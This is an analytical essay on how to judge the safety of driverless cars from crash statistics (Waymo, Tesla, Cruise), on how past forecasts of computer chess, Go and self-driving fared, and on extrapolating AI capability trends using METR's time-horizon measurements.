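The average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA (2026) made this objection when the IIHS study came out, and Teoh and colleagues agree that crashing less often than people doesn't by itself make a system safe. Sober, attentive drivers would be a better standard for what is achievable, but nobody knows how many miles they drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated. Swiss Re's comparison with newer cars, which have better safety features, partly addresses the problem. The reductions in that comparison were 86 percent for property damage and 90 percent for injuries, only slightly smaller than in the comparison with drivers overall.

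Driverless cars can also be compared with professional drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers, counting crashes of all severities. Waymo's crash rate was below the human benchmark, and Cruise's was well above it. The comparison used only about 1 million driverless miles for Waymo and 750,000 for Cruise.

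A more technical objection is that estimates of the human crash rate in San Francisco differ widely. Waymo estimates that human drivers there would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Part of the gap exists because Waymo corrects for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police, which multiplies the human rate by 1/0.68, or 1.47. In Phoenix this correction explains the entire difference between the two studies (1.33 × 1.47 = 1.95, Waymo's figure). In San Francisco it raises 1.27 only to 1.87. The remaining factor of 3.6 presumably comes mostly from Waymo's adjustment for location, which gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars spend most of their time, whereas Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area.

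Some adjustment is clearly right, since crashes are more common per mile in a city centre than in a suburb. But San Francisco accounts for 553 of the 1,024 expected injury crashes, so the overall result depends heavily on the 6.71 figure. Replacing it with 1.87 lowers the expected total to about 625 and Waymo's overall reduction from 82 to 71 percent. Even under this rather harsh test, Waymo has far fewer injury crashes than average drivers. The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the exact percentage because it only covers chance.

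The IIHS figures probably understate the reduction in San Francisco, where they show only 35 percent fewer crashes of all severities. The human rate of police-reported crashes there was about half that of Phoenix, but the rate of injury crashes was almost the same, so the San Francisco police probably record a smaller share of minor crashes.

None of these comparisons adjusts for the time of day, and none includes snow or much freeway driving. They support claims about the streets where Waymo operates, but provide little evidence of how the same software would do elsewhere.

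### More rides at about the same crash rate

Waymo reported 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 in March 2026. That is a doubling about every six and a half months, close to the pace at which training compute has grown. We can infer little from the similarity, because the number of rides depends on how many cars Waymo buys, which cities allow them and how many people want a ride. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the company completed 1.53 million rides in California alone in September 2026, about 357,000 a week. Nearly half of the miles its cars drove there were without a passenger.

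Crash rates come closer to measuring capability. An earlier edition of the Safety Impact page, in which Waymo covered 170.7 million miles up to December 2025, makes it possible to separate out the next six months:

| | Up to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 170.7 million | 100.6 million |
| Injury crashes, Waymo | 122 | 61 |
| Injury crashes, human drivers (expected) | 666 | 358 |
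| Reduction | 82% | 83% |

A much earlier paper by Waymo's researchers, which Jang cites, found an 80 percent reduction after only 7.1 million miles. Waymo has since trained larger models on more data, but by this measure its advantage over human drivers has hardly changed.

The software may have kept improving even though the crash rate stayed nearly flat. Waymo expanded into new areas, which may have been harder, and it revised its methods from time to time. Other people's mistakes also cause many of the remaining crashes. Front-to-rear collisions and those that followed from an earlier crash make up 111 of the 183 injury crashes, and even a perfect driver would be in some of them. A forecaster who plotted the crash rate against Waymo's training compute would find a nearly flat line and might wrongly conclude that more compute no longer helps.

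Waymo's total for crashes with serious injuries was three in both December 2025 and June 2026, although human drivers would have had about 20 more over the distance driven in between. This may overstate the progress, because Waymo counts a crash here only once a police report confirms the injury, and some reports for recent months may not have arrived.

### Failures that crash rates miss

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a video showed a Waymo car in Atlanta driving around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. Austin's school district then reported about 20 similar violations, some of them after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo issued a software recall in December, and the National Transportation Safety Board began its own inquiry in January 2026.

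These violations don't appear in crash statistics because nobody was hit. They also differ from a typical human error because every car in the fleet runs the same software and will tend to repeat the same mistake. An average over millions of miles can look excellent even if the system reliably fails in one uncommon situation. Waymo had an earlier problem of this kind. It recalled more than 1,200 cars whose software had caused them to hit chains, gates and other barriers, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*.

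The safety board is also investigating a January 2026 crash near a school in Santa Monica, in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. According to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and the child had minor injuries. Crash rates can't show whether an attentive person would have driven more slowly there.

### How much a clean record proves

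Suppose crashes happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of having none in n miles is then e^(−rn). A 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a company that drives a million miles without a crash can be 95 percent confident only that its crash rate is below three per million miles.

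Waymo's results by city show why the rule matters. The Safety Impact page reports a 100 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about 10 such crashes over the same distance, so a count of zero is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer of them. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about 1.9, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 15 percent chance of having no such crashes.

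Death rates take many more miles to measure. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how many in *Driving to Safety* (2016), when American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was no higher than that. Estimating the fleet's actual rate to within 20 percent takes about 96 deaths (because 1.96/√96 = 0.2), or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish a car's safety before it went into service.

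*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND paper, was right that test driving alone could not prove a car's safety before launch. Waymo drove only 74,000 miles without a driver in Phoenix in 2020, the year it opened its service to the public. Even a perfect record over that distance would only have ruled out rates above one crash per 25,000 miles, so the company had to rely on supervised driving and simulation. Its fleet has since grown, and at its pace in early 2026 it covers 275 million miles in about 16 months. By the paper's estimate, that distance without a fatality would be enough to show that its fatality rate is no higher than the human rate. The 8.8 billion miles needed to estimate the rate to within 20% would still take more than 40 years. The company says it doesn't yet have enough miles to compare fatal crashes with the human rate.

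### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in a limited area of Austin in June 2025, with an employee aboard as a safety monitor. Its reports to NHTSA list nine crashes between July and November. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, uses a press estimate of roughly 500,000 miles driven to calculate a rate of one crash per 55,000 miles. With only nine crashes, the 95 percent interval for that rate runs from one per 29,000 miles to one per 122,000.

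Jacobs calls this nearly ten times worse than human drivers, who average one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles. That comparison has two faults. First, the human figure seems to count crashes, while a fleet's record counts vehicles in crashes, and most crashes involve more than one vehicle. In 2022 the United States had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, so the average driver was in one about every 300,000 miles. Second, some of Tesla's nine crashes would not have been reported to police. The IIHS estimate that 22 percent are police-reported would leave two, but it applies to the older reporting rules. The share is probably higher under the narrower rules in force since June 2025. Tesla's true rate could therefore be anywhere from about the human level to several times worse.

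CBS News reported that Tesla's filings listed 14 crashes by January 2026, including two with minor injuries. Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* cites an estimate of 800,000 miles, or one crash per 57,000 miles, compared with one per 98,000 for Waymo. Comparing two companies' reports to the same regulator is fairer than comparing either with police records. But the confidence interval for Tesla extends to one crash per 105,000 miles, so the difference could be due to chance, and much of Waymo's record dates from before the rules changed.

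The monitors complicate the comparison further, because they presumably prevented some crashes that the software alone would have had. People also caused some crashes. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that Tesla's crash descriptions, which the company had previously withheld as confidential, show at least two crashes that happened while a remote operator was driving. In one of them, the operator drove up a curb and into a metal fence.

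In July 2026 Tesla said that its robotaxis had covered more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents", as Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*, reports. Even if "notable" included every crash, the rule of three would only exclude rates above one per 127,000 miles. If it means something more serious, the record shows even less. The table uses the human crash rates that Waymo gives for Austin:

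| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles | Expected in 380,000 miles | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.25 | 1.2 | 29% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 2.32 | 0.9 | 41% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 0.17 | 0.06 | 94% |

A fleet as safe as Waymo's in Austin, with 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, would have an 82 percent chance of driving 380,000 miles without an injury crash. So if Tesla really had none over that distance, the record favours its cars being as safe as Waymo's over their matching average human drivers by only about three to one. Waymo's fleet drove that far about every 16 hours in early 2026.

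Later reports are harder to interpret. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, cites eight crashes in about two months of service with Tesla's new purpose-built robotaxi, but we can't calculate a crash rate without the mileage.

Tesla's customer cars, which need a person to supervise the software, provide much more data. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counts 950 crashes with an airbag deployment in NHTSA's data for January to September 2026. That is about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier, and the newsletter argues that crashes rose faster than miles. It points to a shift towards city streets, whose share of miles grew from 36 to 42 percent. However, 414 of the crashes (44 percent) happened off highways, close to the city streets' share of miles, so the shift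 can't explain much of the increase if the two sets of figures cover the same software. The crashes also reflect the performance of both the software and its supervisor, who can become less attentive as the software improves.

### Why the company with more miles wasn't first

More driving data is not enough to make a car reliable. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020, before Tesla had removed the driver from its cars. The safety analysis that Waymo published that autumn covered 6.1 million miles of supervised driving. Even at their 2016 pace of a million miles every ten hours, Tesla's customers would have driven 3.9 billion miles between May 2016 and October 2020, about 640 times as many.

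Mileage overstates how much useful training data a fleet supplies. Given the diminishing returns in Nvidia's scaling study, even several hundred times the mileage may help little. These limits probably reduce Tesla's advantage without eliminating it, because Tesla can look for rare events across a huge fleet and its customers' takeovers show where the software went wrong.

The companies also set themselves different tasks. Waymo began in the suburbs of one city with lidar and detailed maps, while Tesla wanted software that could drive almost anywhere using cameras, which requires a network to learn much more. Tesla's service in Austin partly tests this explanation, because it limited the area but kept the cameras. Tesla still started with monitors aboard, and a year later its unsupervised mileage was tiny. So the size of the area can't have been the only obstacle, although Tesla had not developed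 the software for one city from the start.

Removing the driver is also a business decision, because a company has to be convinced that the car is safe enough and accept the consequences if it isn't. Cruise made that decision with far fewer miles than Tesla had, and its crash rate in San Francisco was well above that of human ride-hail drivers. It stopped driverless operation in October 2023, the same month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The order in which companies removed the driver is therefore not a reliable ranking of their software.

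Nobody has run the experiments that would separate these explanations, such as training Waymo's system without lidar or giving Tesla's software detailed maps. The evidence is too weak to name a single cause, but the difference in tasks seems to matter most, since it affects how much data a system needs. One could still defend the explanation based on data by counting only useful data, meaning recordings of rare events and of the system's own mistakes. Neither company publishes such a count, and a forecaster in 2016 who had only the mileage totals would have picked the wrong company.

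## Past forecasts of chess, Go and driving compared with what happened

We can score old forecasts against fairly clear dates: a computer beat the world chess champion in a match in May 1997, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, and a driverless taxi service opened to the public in October 2020. Many forecasters also gave their reasons, so we can check whether those who extrapolated from computing power did better than those who relied on judgement.

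### Chess: from Simon and Newell to 1990

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. Simon (1998), in *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, traced the forecast to a 1957 conference talk, published the next year. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the talk at length. Simon and Newell pointed to the speed of research and to programs that already worked, such as one that proved mathematical theorems and one that played fair checkers. They did not measure how well the programs played or how fast computers were improving.

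*A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) reports that no program could follow the rules of chess until 1958, and that it took another eight years for one to play like an average tournament player. Such a player had a rating of about 1500, some 1,300 points below Kasparov. Chess programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year between 1957 and 2019, and at that rate closing the gap from 1966 would take 35 years, until 2001. Nobody in 1966 could have known that rate, but a few years of ratings would have shown that programs were not close to beating the champion.

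John McCarthy, another founder of the field, made a more modest forecast in 1968. After losing a friendly game to David Levy, the Scottish champion, he told Levy that a program would beat him within ten years (Levy and Newborn, 1982, *The Levy Bet*). Levy offered to bet £500 against it. He won the bet in 1978 by defeating the program Chess 4.7 (Computer History Museum, *Levy's Bet*), but lost to Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, in 1989. Levy had written in 1973 that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years, and he was right by about a year. In the same passage he speculated that no program would become an International Master before the end of the century, which was much too pessimistic.

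Other sceptics underestimated the programs. A panel of experts in 1984 could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. When a reporter asked Kasparov in January 1988 whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, he answered "No way." Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later.

By 1990 forecasters had a strong machine and a measured trend to work from. Hsu and colleagues, the Deep Thought team, predicted that their next machine would play at a level of 3400 and would defeat Kasparov "perhaps as soon as 1992". Their figures make it possible to reconstruct the calculation:

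- Deep Thought searched 750,000 positions a second and played at about 2600.
- The next machine would search a billion, about 1,330 times as many.
- Each extra ply took about six times the speed, so the machine would search four plies deeper (6⁴ ≈ 1,300).
- Each ply had added about 200 points in the past, which gives 2600 + 4 × 200 = 3400.

The forecast was wrong in two ways. The machine was late, because design of the new chip only got fully under way in 1992 and the first version arrived in 1995, according to Hsu's *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*. The team also overestimated the rating gain from each extra ply of search. Its predicted rating of 3400 was 500 points above Kasparov's record, so reaching his level needed only 300 more points. By the team's rule, 11 million positions a second should have been enough for that. Deep Blue lost to him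 in 1996 at well above that speed, and won only narrowly in 1997 at 126 million, with a better evaluation function. The rule therefore underestimated the necessary speed by a factor of about ten, or about four years of progress at the rate the team's machines were getting faster.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil also worked from search depth. In a book published in 1990, he estimated how many moves ahead a champion-level program had to look and when computers would be fast enough, and he predicted a win by 1998. But a forecast based on judgement did about as well that year. Compute! (1990) reported that Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery expected a computer champion within four years. He was three years too early, while the people building the machine were five years too early.

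### Go: a century that lasted 19 years

Two months after Kasparov's defeat, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, as saying it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". AlphaGo did so less than 19 years later.

The article gave two reasons for pessimism. A Go player has about 200 possible moves per turn, compared with 35 in chess, so even with pruning, a computer as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look 14 single moves ahead. Also, nobody knew how to write an evaluation function for Go, because strong players judge a position by recognising patterns they can't put into rules. David Fotland, who wrote one of the best programs, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless" for Go.

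The first argument doesn't support a wait of a century. Searching Go as deeply as chess takes about (200/35)⁷, or 200,000, times as much work, which is 17.6 doublings of speed. If speed doubled every two years, computers would reach that depth in 2032. The speed of Go programs actually doubled every year, which gives 2015. That date is close to the right answer mostly by luck, since depth would have been of little use without a way to judge positions, and AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue. Hut's estimate depended on the second argument, and the article was right that Go required pattern recognition. The mistake was to assume that programmers would have to write the patterns down, when AlphaGo learned them from games.

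Even shortly before AlphaGo's success, experts overestimated how long it would take a Go program to beat top players. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, guessed in 2014 that it might take another ten years. After AlphaGo succeeded, Elon Musk remarked that many experts had thought it was a decade away.

Extrapolating the simple trend in playing strength would have given a better forecast. By the figures in Grace's 2013 review, Go programs had been gaining about one stone a year. Wei's *Notch one more for computers* describes how Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, a five-time Japanese champion, in March 2013 with a four-stone handicap. At one stone a year, the program would have been his equal in 2017. Ishida was well past his best, and allowing a stone or two for that puts parity with top players in 2018 or 2019. One game is thin evidence, and it is easy to pick a successful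 method after the fact. Still, the data were public, and the forecast needed no theory of how programs would improve.

### Driving: dates from hardware, rules and company plans

Hans Moravec based his forecasts explicitly on computing power, although he dated human-level robots in general rather than driverless cars. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes how his estimates changed:

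| When he made the estimate | Operations a second needed | When he expected the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | About ten years later, with spending on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | About 20 years later, in a supercomputer |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
| 1990s | 100 trillion | About 2030, for $1,000 |

Moravec predicted hardware well. He noted in 2004 that several supercomputers could already do more than 10 trillion operations a second, and Tesla's 2019 car computer passed even his figure of 100 trillion, though in low-precision arithmetic. But Tesla's cars still needed a supervisor in 2024. Hardware forecasts like his combine a cost trend, which he could measure, with an estimate of how much computing a task requires. He had to guess that amount, and his estimate rose a hundredfold in two decades.

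In *Robot*, Moravec (1998) argued that chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. He calculated that Deep Blue had about 3 percent of that power, and thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with 3 percent efficiency. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and 1 or 30 percent would have sounded just as plausible.

The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane made the best-known pessimistic claim about driving in their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*. They wrote that a left turn against oncoming traffic involved so many factors that "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" behind a driver's behaviour. In *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* (2005), they argued that a computer can replace a person only if the information can be put into a form it can use and the processing can be expressed in rules. The rules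 can be deductive, like those of a boarding-pass kiosk, or inductive, meaning that a statistical model estimates them from past cases. They thought the left turn fitted neither type, at least for the time being.

Their second type of rule explicitly included neural networks, the method that later succeeded. Their main example was a mortgage model with 14 inputs, which must have seemed very different from driving in traffic. But ALVINN had learned to steer from camera images 15 years earlier. They did not foresee how much more learned rules could do with far more data and compute.

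*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) used the left-turn passage to show how quickly predictions about automation can become outdated, and *The Second Machine Age* (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2014) made the same point with Google's cars, which still had a person behind the wheel. The passage's claim did turn out to be wrong, but both works called it wrong several years before a company removed the driver.

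People building the cars erred in the other direction and were too optimistic. In a talk in March 2015, Chris Urmson, then head of Google's self-driving car project, said that his 11-year-old son would be able to get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure he didn't need one. Musk, who runs Tesla, said in 2016 that one of its cars would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he promised more than a million robotaxis in 2020, and in July 2025 he said that Tesla's robotaxi service would probably reach half the US population by the end of the year.

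Eponymous Pickle's *Avoiding Left Turns* (2017) reports a more careful forecast by Gill Pratt, who led Toyota's research institute. He estimated in 2017 that perfecting left turns would take five to ten years, because the car has to guess what other people will do. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes at intersections suggests he was about right, if "perfect" means better than human drivers.

### Scoring the forecasts

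"Too early" means that the forecast date came before the event.

| Forecaster | Year | Claim | Grounds | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Computer chess champion by 1967 | First AI programs, pace of research | 1997 | 30 years too early |
| McCarthy | 1968 | Program beats Levy by 1978 | Judgement | 1989 | 11 years too early |
| Kasparov | 1988 | No win over a grandmaster before 2000 | Judgement | 1988 | At least 11 years too late |
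| Adams | 1990 | Computer chess champion by 1994 | Not reported | 1997 | 3 years too early |
| Hsu and colleagues | 1990 | Win over Kasparov perhaps in 1992 | Search speed | 1997 | 5 years too early |
| Kurzweil | 1990 | Win over the champion by 1998 | Search depth and hardware trend | 1997 | Correct, with a year to spare |
| Hut | 1997 | Go may take a century or more | Size of search, need for pattern recognition | 2016 | At least 81 years too late |
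| Coulom | 2014 | Go in perhaps ten years | Judgement | 2016 | 8 years too late |
| Levy and Murnane | 2004 | Left turn in traffic hard to automate | No way to state the rules | Driverless service in 2020 | Too pessimistic, but undated |
| Urmson | 2015 | No need for a licence by late 2019 | Project goal | Service in one area in 2020 | 1 year too early, or 7 and counting |
| Pratt | 2017 | Left turns perfected in 2022–2027 | Difficulty of predicting people | Few intersection crashes by 2026 | Roughly correct |
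| Musk | 2019 | A million robotaxis in 2020 | Company plan | First rides in 2025, with monitors | Over 5 years too early |
| Musk | 2025 | Service for half the US population by year-end | Company plan | Two metropolitan areas, with staff aboard | Missed |

Measuring errors in years makes long-range forecasts look worse than short ones, so it is also useful to compare the predicted wait with the actual one. Simon and Newell predicted a wait of 10 years and it took 40, so they were wrong by a factor of four. Hut and Coulom each predicted a wait about five times too long, although Hut missed by 81 years and Coulom by 8. Hsu and colleagues were wrong by a factor of about three, only slightly better than Simon and Newell.

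The two chess forecasts based on compute missed by fewer years than most of the others, but this is weak evidence for the method. Both were made in 1990, when Deep Thought was already beating grandmasters, and Adams did about as well. Chess programmers had also measured how much strength each increase in speed added, and no forecaster of driving had a similar measurement. Moravec had a good hardware trend but couldn't draw on such a measurement for perception or driving.

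Wrong forecasts were mostly too late for Go and too early for driving, but the forecasters' reasoning explains the direction of the error better than the subject does. Forecasters who started from a working demonstration tended to be too early, in chess as well as driving. Forecasts were too late for both Go and left turns in driving when people argued that the task required human intuition and that nobody could write intuition down.

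### Why the driving dates were too early

Driving demonstrations looked impressive long before the cars were reliable. Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* reports that in 1995 the experimental car Navlab V crossed the United States, driving itself more than 95 percent of the way using a laptop. The car only steered, while people worked the accelerator and brake. In 2016 a self-driving truck delivered 50,000 cans of beer over 120 miles in Colorado. According to Levy's *RoboTruckers* (2021), it had a safety driver and an escort of four patrol cars, three company vehicles and two tow trucks.

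A short demonstration can't distinguish a promising self-driving car from a finished one. Suppose a car completes a ten-mile route without a serious failure 19 times out of 20. That car fails about once every 195 miles, while the average American driver is in a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles. The car would have to become roughly 1,500 times more reliable to match that, but almost no one who took a single ride would notice the improvement.

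The remaining failures are also harder to fix, because they come from many rare situations. A city might have 10 kinds of problem that each occur once every 1,000 miles, 100 kinds that each occur once every 10,000 miles, and 1,000 kinds that each occur once every 100,000 miles. Each group would then cause one failure every 100 miles. Engineers who solve the first 10 problems have fixed everything that keeps coming up in tests, but have removed only a third of the failures. To remove the next third, they have to find and solve 100 more problems, and for the last third, another 1,000. Anyone who extrapolates from progress on the first 10 will expect the work to finish much too soon.

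The required reliability was so high that even rapid improvement took a long time. In the 2007 city race, Boss might have needed human help about every 17 miles. Going from 17 to 300,000 miles takes 14 doublings, so a forecaster in 2007 who expected human-level reliability in five years was assuming that it would double almost three times a year. This comparison overstates the gap, because a call for help is much less serious than a crash, but nobody had evidence of improvement nearly that fast.

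*RoboTruckers* attributes some of the delay to public fear and laws written for human drivers rather than to software. In a 2017 poll, 69 percent of Americans thought riding in an autonomous car would be risky. Forecasts of when the technology would work were sometimes judged by when companies, regulators and customers accepted it.

### Selection, definitions and sales

Famous forecasts are a biased sample, since people repeat the ones that were spectacularly right or wrong. Hut's forecast of a century became a standard anecdote, and the reporter who had interviewed him returned to it in a 2016 article that Deccan Herald reprinted. A 1997 forecast of "about 20 years" would have been almost exactly right, but people would probably have forgotten it.

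Even the same forecast can serve opposite purposes. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* cited Kurzweil's chess prediction as a reason to take him very seriously. AGIRecord, a website that collects failed AI predictions, acknowledges that the prediction was correct but lists it because Kurzweil made it alongside others that failed, such as speech recognition replacing keyboards.

The measured error of a forecast can also change by years depending on how its terms are defined. Deep Blue beat the champion but never held the title, so on a strict reading Simon and Newell's forecast still hasn't come true. Urmson was off by one year if a service around Phoenix counts, and by at least seven if his son had to be able to manage without a licence wherever he lived. Leonard, Mindell and Stayton (2020) reserved the term "fully autonomous" for vehicles that can operate without drivers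 across wide geographical areas, which would put the date later than 2020.

Companies' forecasts differ from others because they help to attract investors, customers and staff. Musk was speaking to investors when he gave his dates for 2020 and 2025, and Urmson presented his as a commitment. By 2017 more than 30 companies said they were working on autonomous vehicles, according to the Center for Global Policy Solutions' *Stick Shift* (2017). Any that expected to take 20 years had little reason to advertise it. The bias towards early dates in driving may therefore partly reflect who was making public forecasts, whereas in Go few people had anything to sell.

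### Less selected forecasts

The roboticist Rodney Brooks avoided much of this selection by publishing a long list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and scoring all of them every year. He expected a driverless taxi service in a major US city no earlier than 2022 if it used fixed pick-up points, and no earlier than 2032 if passengers could choose where to get in and out. He was right to reject the companies' more ambitious schedules. But Waymo opened its San Francisco service, which lets passengers choose their pick-up points, to everyone in June 2024, eight years before his earliest date for such a service. Brooks has stressed that remote staff still help such cars, and his forecast would not be wrong under a definition of "driverless" that excludes remote help. A "no earlier than" date is easier to defend than a single date, since it is wrong only if the event happens early.

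Surveys reduce selection further because they also record forecasts that would never have become famous. In 2016 Katja Grace, who wrote the 2013 review, and her colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The median respondent expected AI to outperform human truck drivers by 2027. That forecast is still open. Aurora began hauling freight in Texas without a driver in 2025, but put an observer back in the cab within weeks at the truck maker's request. Truck drivers also inspect their vehicles, secure loads and deal with customers, so a truck that drives itself on the highway would not be enough to show that the forecast was right.

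The survey took place after AlphaGo's victory, so it can't show what researchers as a group had expected for Go. Its respondents gave a median estimate of about 17 years until a program would beat the best players after training on no more games than those players had played. DeepMind avoided this limit through self-play. Forecasters who had assumed that a program must learn as efficiently as a person does would have expected a much longer wait, because they would have ruled out using compute to generate more games.

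## Extrapolating compute trends to future capabilities

Forecasters now have much better records of compute than the Deep Thought team had in 1990, but an extrapolation still takes the same steps:

1. Choose a measure of the outcome, such as an Elo rating or the average distance between crashes.
2. Fit a formula that relates past values of this measure to the inputs.
3. Project the inputs forward and put them into the formula.
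4. Decide what value a particular use requires, and read off the date.

Any of these steps can go wrong. A measure can stop reflecting improvements in the system, as may have happened with Waymo's crash rate. A trend can change beyond the range of the data used to fit it, as happened when Nvidia's researchers used only small datasets. Inputs can arrive late, as Deep Thought's successor did. Many forecasts also leave out the last step. For example, a forecaster can't put a date on "cars will drive themselves" without specifying how often the car may fail.

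The best-known measure today is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. It plots time horizons against model release dates, so compute isn't a variable in the trend line. Anyone who extends the line assumes that compute, money and research effort will keep growing roughly as they have.

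### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

METR first measured horizons on software and research tasks. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* examined whether other kinds of work follow a similar trend. It reused nine existing benchmarks with public scores and some estimate of how long the tasks take people. For most of them it fitted this curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

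Here t is the time a person needs, h is the system's 50 percent horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks β averages about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. For benchmarks with only an overall published score, METR assumed this slope and searched for the h that would produce that score. For multiple-choice tests it added a term for lucky guesses.

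Horizons for programming, mathematics contests and science questions were all 50 to 200 minutes or more, and doubled every 2 to 6 months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. METR found no area in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

METR needed a different method for Tesla's supervised driving software. It took the mean distance between disengagements from the Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with data from two tracking apps. METR dropped software versions with few miles, gave city and highway miles equal weight, and assumed speeds of 30 mph in the city and 60 mph on the highway. It counted an hour without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task.

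If disengagements occur at a constant rate, k minutes apart on average, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). This chance falls to one half at the horizon, t = k · ln 2, or about 0.69k. For example, a version that averaged 100 miles between disengagements, split evenly between city and highway, would take 100 minutes to cover the city miles and 50 minutes to cover the highway miles. Its k would be 150 minutes and its horizon about 104 minutes.

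By this measure, Tesla's horizon doubled about every 20 months. METR warns that drivers might use the software only where they expect it to work well. It considers it a bigger problem that Waymo, which was probably far ahead, doesn't publish the figures needed for the calculation.

The 20-month doubling time comes from a few years of disengagement data from one company, Tesla. At that rate, the 14 doublings needed to get from Boss's reliability in 2007 to an average American driver's would take until about 2031. But Waymo's driverless cars were already doing better than that average by the end of 2024. Although this comparison is rough, driving systems as a whole seem to have improved faster than Tesla's data imply.

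The comparison also mixes road data with benchmark scores. METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, since developers can run and score the tasks cheaply and train their models on similar ones. Researchers may also tend to publish benchmarks in areas where they expect rapid progress. So part of the gap between 20 months and 2 to 6 months could come from how progress was measured rather than from a difference between driving and software.

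The estimates of human time are rough too. METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 mathematics problems, 24 of which he solved, and based the times for programming puzzles on his own practice for job interviews. The approach failed for questions about videos, because models did about as well on long videos as on short ones. METR also cites an observation that chess engines plausibly have time horizons of years, but such a horizon would not show that they can do anything besides play chess.

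### The software trend in 2026

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of software and research tasks from 170 to 228. On the new set, the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and the estimate for a version of the older GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, which made the trend steeper even though the models had not changed. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the changed tasks and random variation between runs, and to a lesser extent to new testing software.

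Long tasks are the weakest part of the measurement. METR had 31 tasks that it expected to take people at least eight hours, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, or 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent horizons by up to 20 percent.

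*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's tasks. METR can find a model's limit only if the model fails enough tasks, and the newest models were failing too few.

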